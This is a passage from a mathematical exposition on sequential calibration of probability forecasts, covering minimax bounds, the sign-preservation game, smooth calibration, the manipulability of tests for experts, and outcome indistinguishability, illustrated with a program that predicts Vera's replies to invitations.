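A finer grid reduces the rounding error but leaves fewer rounds at each value over which random errors can average out. For a million rounds, the bound is about 51,600 with ten values and 16,300 with a thousand. Choosing $N=T^{1/3}$ makes the rounding and chance terms equal and gives a total bound of $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, that means 100 values and a bound of 10,000, or 0.01 per round, with each term contributing 5,000.

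By the minimax theorem, the forecaster has a randomized strategy that achieves the same bound against every adversary, on average over both players' coin tosses, without knowing the adversary's strategy. The theorem proves only that this strategy exists, and finding it by search is infeasible. With just two forecast values and three rounds, the forecaster already has $2^{21}$ deterministic strategies, about two million. But other proofs are constructive, and Foster published an explicit method in 1999 that achieves the same rate.

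### Forecasting something other than the truth

An adversary can make the forecaster in Hart's proof perform as badly as the bound allows. In an example from Qiao and Valiant, the adversary divides the game into $T^{1/3}$ stretches and raises the probability by an equal step from each stretch to the next. A forecaster who states the true probabilities has an error of order $T^{2/3}$, because chance produces a separate error at each probability and these errors add up.

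Yet the forecaster can keep the error to order $\sqrt T$ against the same adversary by making the same forecast every round: the average of all the probabilities. All the chance errors then fall on one forecast value, where most of them cancel.

A forecaster can also cancel out past calibration error by making false forecasts later. Suppose the chance of rain is 50% on each of ten days, and rain is then certain for the next ten. The forecaster says 50% on each of the first ten days, and it rains on three of them. If it then keeps stating the true probabilities, its calibration error stays at 2. If it instead says 50% on the first four days of certain rain, and the true probabilities after that, it will have rained on 7 of the 14 days with a 50% forecast, and the error will be zero.

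An imitator that did this would answer at random for Vera when her answer was certain. A forecaster can thus lower its calibration error by being wrong about individual rounds. This also makes lower bounds hard to prove, since the adversary has to allow for forecasters who don't try to state the truth. For a long time the only known lower bound was of order $\sqrt T$, which the adversary can force by choosing outcomes with fair coin tosses.

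### The sign-preservation game

Qiao and Valiant proved the first lower bound above $\sqrt T$ by reducing the problem to a game on a row of numbered cells. In each round, one player, the pointer, picks an empty cell, and the other, the labeler, puts a plus or a minus in it. A plus disappears when the pointer later picks a cell to its left, and a minus when the pointer later picks one to its right. The pointer wants as many signs as possible to survive and can end the game at any time.

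With seven cells, the pointer can make three signs survive. It starts with cell 4. If the labeler plays a plus, the pointer stays to the right of it and picks cell 6. If the labeler then plays a minus, the pointer picks cell 5, which is to the right of the plus and to the left of the minus. All three signs are still there, and the pointer stops, because picking cell 7 would remove the minus in cell 6 and picking cell 1, 2 or 3 would remove the plus in cell 4.

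Each cell corresponds to a probability, with lower ones on the left. When the pointer picks a cell, the adversary in the forecasting game draws a long run of outcomes with that probability. If the forecaster states roughly the true probability, chance leaves an error at that value, represented by a plus if there were too many 1s and a minus if there were too few. To cancel an excess of 1s, the forecaster must repeat the old forecast when the true probability is lower, which is possible only if the adversary moves left. The surviving signs therefore correspond to errors that the forecaster can't easily cancel.

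A forecaster might also stay far from the true probabilities, as in the example with the overall average. Its calibration error then becomes large at some point during the game, even if it would have been small at the end. The adversary can preserve at least half of this error by changing its strategy at that point. If the error has reached $B$, either the forecast values with too many 1s or those with too few account for at least $B/2$. In the first case, the adversary produces only 1s from then on, and no forecast can reduce the excess. In the second case, it produces only 0s.

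Halving the row each time, as in the example, secures eight signs in eight rounds on 255 cells. Qiao and Valiant extend this by nesting boards inside boards. On $255^k$ cells, the pointer can then secure at least $4.5^k$ signs in $8^k$ rounds, which gives a calibration error of order $T^{0.528}$.

*Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* changes the game to let the pointer pick a cell again once its sign is gone, and to let the labeler choose which removable signs to remove. A good strategy for either player then gives a result about calibration. If the pointer can secure about $n^\beta$ signs in $n^\alpha$ rounds on $n$ cells, an adversary can force an error of about $T^{(\beta+1)/(\alpha+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the pointer could secure a fixed share of $n$ signs in $n$ rounds, the exponent would be 2/3 and Foster and Vohra's rate would be essentially optimal.

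But the labeler has a strategy that leaves at most about $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ signs, for some small $\varepsilon>0$. A forecaster can use this strategy to decide whether to forecast slightly above or below the true probability. The errors then have the signs the labeler chose, so later rounds can cancel more of them. This gives an error of order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$, the first improvement on $T^{2/3}$. The same work raises the lower bound to $T^{0.54389}$, using an oblivious adversary.

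The improved forecaster also relied on the minimax theorem, so nobody could run it. In *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (July 2026), Zhang replaced the true probabilities, which a real forecaster doesn't know, with estimates, and added a correction for the errors in those estimates. The running time, of order $T^{7/2}\log T$, is efficient in the theoretical sense, but a million rounds would take about $2\times10^{22}$ steps, or some 600,000 years at a billion steps per second.

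Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3 in October 2026. They found a simpler strategy for the labeler and a forecaster that needs fewer simultaneous copies of the game. Here are the known rates and their values for a million rounds, ignoring constants:

| Bound on calibration error | Rate | Total for $10^6$ rounds | Per round |
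|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, 1998 | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | 0.0100 |
| Upper bound, 2026 | $T^{0.662942288}$ | 9,500 | 0.0095 |
| Lower bound, 2024 | $T^{0.54389}$ | 1,830 | 0.0018 |
| Lower bound, 2020 | $T^{0.528}$ | 1,470 | 0.0015 |
| Lower bound from fair coins | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 | 0.0010 |

The ignored constants could easily outweigh the 5% difference between the two upper bounds. Even without them, the newer bound would be half the older one only after about $10^{81}$ rounds. The improvement matters because it shows that 2/3 isn't the true exponent. The true exponent lies between 0.544 and 0.663, but nobody knows where.

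### Pooling nearby forecasts

Calibration error treats 50% and 50.01% as separate forecasts. If it rains on five days out of ten and the forecast is 50% every day, the calibration error is zero. If the forecasts are instead 50.01%, 50.02% and so on up to 50.10%, each day is in its own group and the error rises to about 5.

This is a practical problem for neural networks, which seldom output exactly the same probability twice. If a million forecasts are all different and all close to 50%, the calibration error is about half a million, even if every forecast is the true probability. Forecasts can be sorted into bins, such as 40% to 50% and 50% to 60%, but then the error depends on which side of a bin's edge each forecast falls. If the forecasts alternate between 49.99% and 50.01%, tiny changes can move all the rainy days into one bin and all the dry days into the other. Qiao and Zheng (2024)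 point out in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* that there is no consensus on how to choose the bins.

Smooth calibration error avoids bins by requiring the weights to change gradually with the forecast:

$$\text{smCal}_T=\sup_f\ \sum_{t=1}^T f(p_t)\,(y_t-p_t),$$

where $f$ takes values between −1 and 1 and satisfies $|f(p)-f(p')|\le|p-p'|$. Without the second condition, the formula would give the ordinary calibration error. In the ten-day rain record, the weights at 50% and 80% can now differ by at most 0.3. The best choice is −0.7 at 50% and −1 at 80%, which gives $-0.7\times1+1\times1.4=0.7$, compared with an ordinary error of 2.4.

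The difference between ordinary and smooth calibration error is far greater for Laplace's rule in alternating weather. The forecasts before dry days get closer and closer to one half, so a weight that changes gradually with the forecast is nearly the same for them as for the forecasts before rainy days. After a million days, the ordinary error is over 500,000 and the smooth error is less than 5. The ordinary error is so large almost entirely because it counts forecasts as close as 50% and 50.0001% separately.

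Whether such differences matter depends on how one uses the forecasts. Someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is above 50% would get wet on every rainy day in this example. Ji and Gu say smooth calibration is the property that matters to people whose decisions change gradually with the forecast. An imitator that answers yes with the forecast probability behaves this way, because changing the forecast by 0.0001 changes its chance of answering yes by only 0.0001. But the same change can flip the decision of a filter that blocks a message when the forecast probability exceeds a fixed threshold.

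### A deterministic forecaster

The calibration distance instead measures how far the forecasts would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. It is the smallest value of $\sum_t |p_t-z_t|$ over all perfectly calibrated sequences $z_1,\dots,z_T$. In the rain record, changing the forecasts of 50% and 80% to 60% makes them perfectly calibrated, since it rained on three of those five days. This moves two forecasts by 0.1 and three by 0.2, so the distance is at most 0.8. The smooth calibration error is at most twice the calibration distance.

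Qiao and Zheng used a minimax argument to show that a forecaster can keep the calibration distance to order $\sqrt T$, but finding its strategy would require solving an extremely large game. They asked for an explicit, efficient and deterministic forecaster, which Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) provided in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration*.

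The forecaster uses the values $0,\frac1m,\frac2m,\dots,1$ and keeps an account for each, starting at zero. In every round, it does the following:

1. It finds two neighboring values such that the account of the lower one is zero or negative and the account of the upper one is zero or positive.
2. It states either of the two.
3. After seeing the outcome, it assigns the round to the upper value if the outcome was 1 and to the lower value if it was 0. It then adds that value minus the outcome to the value's account.

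A suitable pair always exists. The account of the value 0 is never positive and that of the value 1 is never negative, so the accounts must go from zero or below to zero or above somewhere between them.

Suppose $m=10$, the account of 0.5 is −0.5, and the account of 0.6 is 0.2. The forecaster can say that Vera will accept with probability 0.5. If she accepts, the account of 0.6 changes by $0.6-1=-0.4$ and becomes −0.2. If she declines, the account of 0.5 changes by 0.5 and becomes zero.

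An account that is zero or positive can only go down in that round, and an account that is zero or negative can only go up. No change is larger than 1, so every account always stays between −1 and 1. If the forecaster had stated the value to which it assigned each round, its calibration error would be at most $m+1$, since there are $m+1$ accounts.

The forecaster couldn't have stated those values, because it chooses between them only after seeing the outcome. But what it did state was never more than $1/m$ away. The stated forecasts are thus within a total of $T/m$ of a sequence whose own distance to perfect calibration is at most $m+1$. Setting $m=\sqrt T$ gives

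$$\text{calibration distance}\;\le\;\frac Tm+m+1\;=\;2\sqrt T+1.$$

For a million rounds, this bound is 2,001, or about 0.002 per round, and it implies a smooth calibration error of at most 4,002. The guarantee involves no probability and holds on every sequence, even if Vera sees each forecast before she answers. The impossibility proof shows that she could still give this forecaster an ordinary calibration error of at least $T/2$ in that case.

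### Why nobody can do better than the square root

Qiao and Zheng found that fair coin tosses do not establish $\sqrt T$ as the best possible rate for smooth calibration, because the forecaster can correct for chance. If the forecast is always 50%, chance alone leaves an error of order $\sqrt T$. But if there have been ten more heads than the forecasts implied, the forecaster can say 51% for a while. Each forecast of 51% is too high by 0.01, so a thousand of them remove the excess on average. Smooth calibration pools forecasts of 50% and 51%, so the correction adds little error. Against fair coins, a forecaster can keep the calibration distance to order $(\log T)^{3/2}$, which is about 50 for a million rounds if one ignores constants.

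Qiao and Zheng's own lower bound was of order $T^{1/3}$. Ji and Gu raised it to $\sqrt T$ with an adversary that makes these corrections expensive. The adversary keeps track of

$$S=\sum_{s\le t}(y_s-p_s),$$

the number of 1s so far minus the number that the forecasts implied. It sets a threshold of $r=\sqrt T/3$. As long as $|S|$ is below the threshold, the adversary draws a 1 with probability

$$q=\frac12+\frac{S}{4r},$$

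which always lies between 1/4 and 3/4. If $|S|$ reaches the threshold, the adversary repeats one outcome until the end, producing only 1s if $S$ is positive and only 0s if it is negative. No forecast can then reduce $|S|$, and a constant weight of 1 or −1 shows a smooth calibration error of at least $r$. For a million rounds, that is 333.

To stay below the threshold, the forecaster has to push $S$ back towards zero. When $S$ is positive, this means stating a probability above $q$, but $q$ is already above one half. The forecasts become too extreme, and the weight $\frac12-p$ picks this up. Its expected contribution in one round is

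$$\Big(\frac12-p\Big)(q-p)=(q-p)^2-\frac{S}{4r}(q-p).$$

With a million rounds and $S=100$, the adversary's probability is 0.575. A forecaster who says 0.585 reduces $S$ by 0.01 on average and adds 0.00085 to the error. Against a fair coin, saying 0.51 instead of 0.50 reduces $S$ by the same amount but adds only 0.0001 to the error.

The proof compares this cost with the growth of $S^2$. In one round, $S^2$ changes on average by

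$$q(1-q)+(q-p)^2+2S(q-p).$$

Multiplying this by $1/(8r)$ and adding it to the previous expression makes the terms with $S(q-p)$ cancel. What remains is at least $q(1-q)/(8r)$, whatever the forecaster does. Since $q(1-q)$ is at least 3/16, the sum over $T$ rounds is at least $9\sqrt T/128$ if the adversary never reaches the threshold. The forecaster can only choose whether the error appears in $S$ or in the cost of corrections, and gradual weights can detect both. After allowing for games that do reach the threshold, Ji and Gu obtain

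$$\mathbb E[\text{smCal}_T]\;\ge\;\frac{9}{155}\sqrt T .$$

For a million rounds, the right-hand side is 58, while the deterministic forecaster guarantees at most 4,002. Both bounds grow as $\sqrt T$, so the growth rate is known, although the constants are still far apart.

The bound also holds for Ji and Gu's oblivious adversary, which plays against the forecaster's average forecast. For each of the weights in the proof, the total is a convex function of the forecasts, so randomizing around an average can't lower its expected value. Therefore, neither private coins nor hiding the forecasts from Vera can improve the rate of smooth calibration.

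## What passing a test shows about a forecaster's knowledge

If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day has a calibration error of zero after any even number of days. A forecaster who says 100% before every rainy day and 0% before every dry one also has zero error. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use this pair to argue that calibration can't identify experts, since the first forecaster needs to know nothing about the weather. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, add a forecaster who says 90% before rainy days and 10% before dry ones. These forecasts aren't calibrated, but they are more useful than a constant 50% to anyone planning a picnic.

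More tests can rule out more forecasters who don't understand the weather, but even a long list may not rule out all of them. If rain falls every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% fails when odd and even days are checked separately. But if two dry days alternate with two rainy days, half of the odd days and half of the even days are rainy, so the same forecaster passes. That forecaster would fail a test restricted to days that follow two dry days, because rain is then certain.

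### Passing every test on a list

In *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, Lehrer (2001) studied tests called checking rules, which use the outcomes so far to determine whether the next day counts and which event to check on it. A forecaster passes if, over the days that count, the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency shrinks to zero. Lehrer proved that for any countable list of checking rules (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), some forecaster passes all of them on every sequence of outcomes. Passing these tests therefore doesn't show that a forecaster knows how the outcomes are generated.

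A countable list can include every rule that a computer program could carry out, but then no program could compute the forecasts. The forecaster can be deterministic because these rules, unlike ordinary calibration, don't sort days by the current forecast.

Smorodinsky, Vohra and Sandroni (2003), in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, also split the days that each rule selects into forecast bands, such as 40% to 50%, and compared forecasts with outcomes in each band. A forecaster who randomizes can still pass every comparison in the long run, for any countable collection of rules and bands.

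### Why a cleverer exam doesn't help

An examiner could also do something other than compare averages. Let an exam be any procedure that takes the record of forecasts and outcomes and returns pass or fail. (The literature calls this a test too.) Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved a theorem about all such exams under three assumptions:

1. The exam ends after a fixed number of rounds $n$, and the result depends only on the $n$ forecasts and outcomes.
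2. Whatever random process produces the outcomes, a forecaster who states its true probabilities passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.
3. The forecaster knows the exam and may randomize.

Then a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can also pass with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, on every sequence of outcomes. In symbols, let $E(p,y)=1$ if forecasts $p$ pass on outcomes $y$, and let $f(y)$ be the forecasts that a rule $f$ makes along $y$. There is a probability distribution $\xi$ over forecasting rules such that

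$$\Pr_{f\sim\xi}\big[E(f(y),y)=1\big]\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } y\in\{0,1\}^n.$$

The proof considers a game in which Nature chooses the outcomes and the forecaster wins by passing the test, and it swaps the order of play as Hart's proof of calibration does. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, it could state the true probabilities and, by the second assumption, win with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. A minimax theorem then gives one randomized strategy that wins with at least that probability against every choice by Nature. Sandroni used Fan's minimax theorem because the forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities and von Neumann's covers only finite games.

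Even if Nature chooses at random among several processes, some forecaster can still pass the test. Foster and Vohra point out that such a random choice is itself a process, and the test has to pass a forecaster who states that process's probabilities.

A simple exam shows how the second assumption limits the examiner. It lasts one round and fails a forecaster that gave the outcome a probability below 1%. True forecasts pass at least 99% of the time, but a forecast of 50% always passes. A longer exam might compare the forecaster's average log loss with the loss that its own forecasts imply. A constant forecast of 50% passes this one too, because its log loss is the same whatever happens. Foster and Vohra note that the examiner can't compare the loss with the true process's entropy instead, because the examiner doesn't know that entropy.

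Giving a test unlimited time doesn't stop an ignorant forecaster from passing either. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, study tests that can reject a forecaster at any time. A forecaster passes if it is never rejected. Their only restriction is that a rejection may not depend on what the forecaster would predict in later rounds. If true forecasts pass with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, an ignorant forecaster can pass with probability at least $1-\varepsilon-\delta$ on every sequence, for any $\delta>0$. It needs to randomize only once, when it picks its forecasting rule at the start. The theorem covers both likelihood and calibration tests.

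The proof again uses a minimax argument. The added difficulty is making the forecaster's set of strategies compact, and Olszewski and Sandroni do this by allowing only a finite, carefully chosen set of forecasts in each round. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, dropped the requirement that rejection come at some finite time. His theorem applies when the forecaster predicts one round at a time, and it covers all tests that are Borel functions, a very broad class.

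Olszewski and Sandroni also restate their result as a contract. Suppose an expert receives a fee for forecasts and pays a fine of $100,000 on failing a test that true forecasts fail at most 1% of the time. An informed expert expects to pay at most $1,000 in fines, so a fee of $1,000 is enough to attract one. But at any higher fee an ignorant expert will accept too, because the right randomized strategy keeps the expected fine below the fee on every sequence. Raising the fine to $1 million doesn't deter ignorant experts, because the fee must then rise to $10,000 to keep attracting informed ones.

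### Ways to catch an ignorant forecaster

An examiner can get around these theorems by dropping one of their assumptions, though every way of doing so has a cost.

One option is to keep the test secret. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy has a positive chance of passing every test on every sequence, even if the tests are limited to those that true forecasts pass at least half the time. Secrecy can therefore work, as long as whoever builds the forecaster doesn't guess what the examiner will check. Drawing the test at random isn't enough if the forecaster knows the odds, because a random mixture of tests is itself a test.

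A test can also demand more than one forecast at a time. In *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2005), the forecaster must state a complete theory before the first outcome, giving a probability for the next outcome after every possible history. The test assigns to each theory a set of infinite sequences that has probability 1 under that theory, and the forecaster passes if the actual sequence is in the set. For the theory that the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, for example, the set might contain only sequences in which the share of heads tends to one half.

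These sets are topologically small (the technical term is "first category"). Each consists of countably many pieces, and any finite history can continue in a way that rules out a given piece for good. Dekel and Feinberg show how to choose the sets so that, however a forecaster randomizes among theories, it fails with probability 1 on many sequences. "Many" is also meant topologically, and doesn't imply that such a sequence is likely. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that can't be proved or refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. Foster and Vohra report that Olszewski and Sandroni later found a test that doesn't require this assumption.

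A neural network with fixed weights already provides a complete theory, since one can compute its probabilities after any text. The obstacle is how long the exam takes. Some versions reject an ignorant forecaster after finitely many rounds, but Foster and Vohra warn that the number can be extremely large and depends on the forecaster. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) shows that an ignorant forecaster can avoid rejection for any number of rounds fixed in advance, on any exam that doesn't reject true theories. Seeing the complete theory therefore doesn't help an examiner who has a deadline.

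An examiner can also make assumptions about the process that generates the outcomes. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs an exam that ignorant forecasters can't be sure of passing, but it reliably passes true forecasts only if the process is exchangeable, meaning that the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. Vera's replies wouldn't be exchangeable if she tended to decline after a run of late nights. Stronger assumptions can make the forecaster unnecessary. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that if the examiner knew the outcomes were independent draws from one distribution, she could learn that distribution from the data herself.

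### Limits on computation

The minimax theorem proves that a successful ignorant forecaster exists, but it may require too much computation to run. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, use this to design a test based on factoring. The outcomes are interpreted as a number followed by a list of its supposed prime factors. A forecaster fails if the factors are correct and it gave them a probability below $\varepsilon$ after the number appeared, and passes otherwise.

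True forecasts fail with probability less than $\varepsilon$, because factors whose true probability is below $\varepsilon$ appear less often than that. But an ignorant forecaster that passes on every sequence must give the correct factors of every number a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. Anyone could then factor a number by sampling from the forecasts on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ times and checking each answer. If factoring is as hard as Cao and Vempala assume, no efficient forecaster can pass. A variant of the test requires the forecaster to solve even harder problems. Grading either version takes time proportional to the length of the record.

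A forecaster can fail the exam only if someone actually produces numbers with their factors. On Vera's replies to invitations, almost certainly every forecaster would pass. An ignorant forecaster can still easily pass many exams that matter in practice, such as smooth calibration, which the deterministic forecaster with its table of accounts passes with almost no computation.

Fortnow and Vohra also show that an examiner with somewhat more computing time than the forecaster can always design an exam that the forecaster fails on some process. If the forecaster is deterministic, the examiner runs the forecaster's rule and, in each round, writes down the outcome that the rule gives the lower probability. After seven rounds, the forecaster has given the resulting sequence a probability of at most $1/128$. A forecaster fails the exam if this sequence occurs and the forecaster gave it a probability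 below 1%. True forecasts therefore pass with probability at least 99%, but the examined forecaster fails if the process always produces this sequence. Foster and Vohra conclude that one should be skeptical when a forecaster passes a test that is vastly simpler than the forecaster.

### Comparing forecasters

Telling which of two forecasters is informed is easier than certifying one alone. Foster and Vohra describe a 2008 result by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, whose test can be read as a comparison of likelihoods. If one of the two forecasters knows the true process, the test identifies that forecaster within a fixed number of rounds, with any desired reliability. It requires neither knowledge of the process nor complete theories from the forecasters. The exception is when the two make nearly the same forecasts, in which case it hardly matters which one a user follows.

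Suppose the first forecaster always says that Vera will accept with probability 0.8, which is correct, and the second always says 0.5. Each yes multiplies the ratio of the first forecaster's likelihood to the second's by 1.6, and each no multiplies it by 0.4. The natural logarithm of the ratio grows by 0.193 per reply on average, so the ratio reaches 100 after about 24 replies. If the true probability were 0.5, the ratio would have at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

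Comparing two forecasters relies on the assumption that one of them knows the truth. Foster and Vohra report a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that, if neither does, both can still pass with false forecasts. A forecaster who knows both its rival's rule and the method of comparison also knows the test in advance, so Sandroni's theorem applies again. For imitators, a comparison can show that one program predicts Vera better than another, but the better program may still be far from her true probabilities.

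### Accuracy as well as calibration

Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. It is the sum of two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t(p_t-y_t)^2}_{\text{Brier}}\;=\;\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t\big(y_t-\bar y(p_t)\big)^2}_{\text{refinement}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t\big(p_t-\bar y(p_t)\big)^2}_{\text{calibration}},$$

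where $\bar y(p)$ is the share of 1s among the rounds with forecast $p$. Lower is better for all three. The calibration score is large if the numbers attached to the groups of days are wrong. The refinement score is large if days with the same forecast turn out differently, which suggests that the forecaster can't tell them apart.

Here are the scores for the ten-day rain record from the discussion of calibration error, with the original forecasts in the first row:

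| Forecasts | Calibration | Refinement | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50% and 80%, as stated | 0.115 | 0.147 | 0.262 |
| 40% every day | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| The same groups, relabeled 20%, 100% and 33% | 0 | 0.147 | 0.147 |

The constant forecast of 40% has a better Brier score than the original forecaster. But the original forecaster sorted the days better, and replacing each of its forecasts with the frequency observed on the days it gave that forecast makes it much more accurate than the constant.

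That correction uses the whole record, so it comes too late to help. Foster and Hart prove that correcting each forecast as it comes in can do as well in the long run, and they call this calibeating. Each forecast is replaced with the frequency of rain on the previous days that had the same forecast. Suppose rainy and dry days alternate, and a forecaster says 75% before each rainy day and 25% before each dry day. After one day of each kind, the corrected forecasts are 100% and 0%, and they are right from then on. The guarantee holds for any forecasts and any weather, even if an adversary picks the weather.

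The corrected forecasts may be uncalibrated, but a randomized version of the method produces calibrated forecasts that are at least as accurate as the originals in the long run. A developer could apply this version to a trained imitator by using Vera's real replies to correct its forecasts. If the imitator is a network that almost never repeats a probability, the developer would need to round its forecasts first.

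Requiring accuracy doesn't make a test certify a forecaster's knowledge, because the right pass mark depends on how predictable the outcomes are, which the tester doesn't know. Log loss has the same problem. The refinement score alone would be a worse guide, since a forecaster who never repeats a forecast gets zero, the best possible score.

### What a pass does establish

A program can pass the evening test only if the number of evening invitations Vera accepts is close to the number that the forecasts imply. Economists call a test manipulable if an ignorant forecaster can pass it, but an ignorant program that passes this test hasn't cheated, because its forecasts still had to imply a number close to the actual one.

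Passing the tests doesn't show that the program knows Vera's probabilities, because a program that knew nothing could also have passed. But the quantities that the tests measure are correct either way. Answers in a school exam matter mainly as evidence of what a pupil could do with other questions, whereas someone who only wants to know how many evening invitations Vera accepts needs just the tested quantity.

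On this view, people who use forecasts often don't need proof that the forecaster is informed. Perdomo and Recht write that, for the purposes of the chosen tests, one can look back on the outcomes as if they had been drawn with the forecast probabilities. If a friend gives a dinner every week and buys food according to the forecasts of a program that passes the yes-counting test, the friend will buy about the right total over the year. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* notes that the literature on testing doesn't explain how anyone benefits from learning whether an expert is informed, whereas in decision theory information is valuable because it improves decisions. Foster and Vohra similarly suggest that a forecaster needn't know the truth if acting on its errors does little harm.

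People use forecasts for decisions they haven't made yet. Perdomo and Recht say that treating past rates as a guide to the future requires assuming that the process stays stable, and that no statistic of the record can establish this. Foster and Vohra distinguish calibration, which ensures that forecasts agree with past outcomes, from merging, which ensures that they will agree with future ones. Merging requires passing all possible checking rules, so passing a countable list of them isn't enough.

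The friend may also ask something that isn't on the list, such as whether to cook for Vera this Friday. If Vera accepts every second invitation, a constant forecast of 50% gives the right yearly total but doesn't help the friend decide about Friday. Someone who knew her pattern could answer both questions.

Even a forecaster that keeps receiving Vera's replies has a useful guarantee only over long periods. Suppose the summed error on a test is guaranteed to be at most $\sqrt T$ in either direction after any number of rounds $T$. The sum could be 100 in one direction after 10,000 invitations and 100 in the other after 10,100, so the bound allows an error of 200 over the last 100 invitations. But each invitation can change the sum by at most 1, so the error over those 100 can't exceed 100 anyway, and the bound doesn't restrict it.

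## Indistinguishability from the truth to a bounded class of tests

An imitator that passes a short list of tests may not help with the next question someone asks. One remedy is to use an enormous list, such as every test that a program of a given size could run. This is possible if the cases come from a fixed distribution, as they would if Vera's friends kept sending the same mix of invitations and she kept answering them in the same way.

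Let $g(x)$ be the true probability that Vera accepts invitation $x$, and let $p(x)$ be the forecast. In symbols, *Outcome Indistinguishability* requires that, for a chosen error $\varepsilon$, every test $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\Big|\Pr\big[f(x,y)=1\big]-\Pr\big[f(x,\tilde y)=1\big]\Big|\;\le\;\varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is Vera's real reply and $\tilde y$ is a simulated one, drawn with probability $p(x)$. The invitations have the same distribution in both terms. A forecaster who states $g(x)$ has a gap of zero on every test.

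The forecasts can also pass the tests while being far from $g$. Suppose Vera accepts an invitation whenever a cryptographic function of its text, computed with a secret key, equals 1. Her replies are then determined, but nobody without the key can efficiently tell them from coin tosses. A forecast of 50% for every invitation would pass all efficient tests, although its total variation distance from the truth is 0.5 every time. *Outcome Indistinguishability* describes this as learning an incorrect model that no efficient inspection can detect.

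### Four levels of access

How demanding the definition is also depends on what information a test can use. *Outcome Indistinguishability* illustrates this with a medical board that audits a program for estimating patients' chances of surviving five years. The board receives patients' files with outcomes and has to decide whether the outcomes are real or simulated. It may have four levels of access to the program:

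1. No access: the board has only the files and the outcomes.
2. Sample access: it also has the program's forecast for each of these patients.
3. Oracle access: it can also run the program on any other patient, real or invented.
4. Code access: it can read the program itself.

The forecasts are the same whether the outcomes are real or simulated, so the board can't tell from the forecasts alone whether the outcomes are real. But it can use the forecasts to decide which outcomes to check. For example, if the program gave a group of patients a 90% chance of survival, the board can check whether about 90% of them survived.

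People who only read an imitator's messages are at the first level. A friend who can chat with it freely is closer to the third level, because they can send it the same invitation many times and estimate its forecast from the replies. If a developer publishes the network's weights, people can run tests at the fourth level.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

The first two levels amount to conditions on the forecast errors, because a test on yes-or-no replies only weights these errors. For a first-level test, the weight is $c(x)=f(x,1)-f(x,0)$. Since $f(x,y)=f(x,0)+y\,c(x)$ and the term $f(x,0)$ cancels,

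$$\mathbb E\,f(x,y)-\mathbb E\,f(x,\tilde y)=\mathbb E\big[c(x)\,(y-p(x))\big].$$

A forecaster passes if this is close to zero for every weight function $c$ that comes from a test in the class, a condition called multiaccuracy. For the evening test, multiaccuracy means that the forecasts for evening invitations are right on average.

The guarantee is weak for small groups, because the gap is the group's average error multiplied by its share of all cases. If 2% of the invitations are for the evening, a gap of 0.01 allows the evening forecasts to be off by 0.5 on average. A developer who cares about a rare kind of message therefore has to choose an $\varepsilon$ well below its frequency.

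At the second level, the weight can also depend on the forecast, so the condition becomes $\mathbb E[c(x,p(x))\,(y-p(x))]\approx0$. One such test checks whether the invitation was for the evening, the forecast was 80%, and Vera said yes. If the forecaster passes, Vera accepts about 80% of the evening invitations with that forecast, unless these are too rare to affect the result much. Passing such a test for every group and every forecast value requires the forecaster to be calibrated within each group, which is called multicalibration.

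Suppose half of Vera's evening invitations are to dinners and half are to films, and she accepts 60% of each. The program forecasts 80% for dinners and 40% for films. Its evening forecasts average 60%, so it passes the evening test. It fails a test that can use the forecasts, because she accepts only 60% of the evening invitations with a forecast of 80%. A first-level test could also have caught the mistake, but only if someone had included one for dinners.

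### Correcting the forecast until no test succeeds

A forecaster need not be as complicated as Vera to pass every test in a huge class. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, boosting, and efficiently simulating every high-entropy distribution*, proved that however complicated the truth is, some forecaster passes all the tests and is only moderately more complicated than the tests. This result is known as the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma, after a theorem by Szemerédi about large graphs. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, point out that the property it guarantees is equivalent to multiaccuracy.

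The proof constructs the forecaster by repeated correction, in the style of a machine-learning method called boosting. All weights lie between −1 and 1.

1. Start with a forecast of 1/2 for every case.
2. Look for a test whose gap is larger than $\varepsilon$. Let $c$ be its weight function, with the sign reversed if necessary so that $\mathbb E[c(x)(y-p(x))]>\varepsilon$.
3. If there is no such test, stop.
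4. Otherwise, replace $p(x)$ with $p(x)+\varepsilon\,c(x)$, change any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1, and return to step 2.

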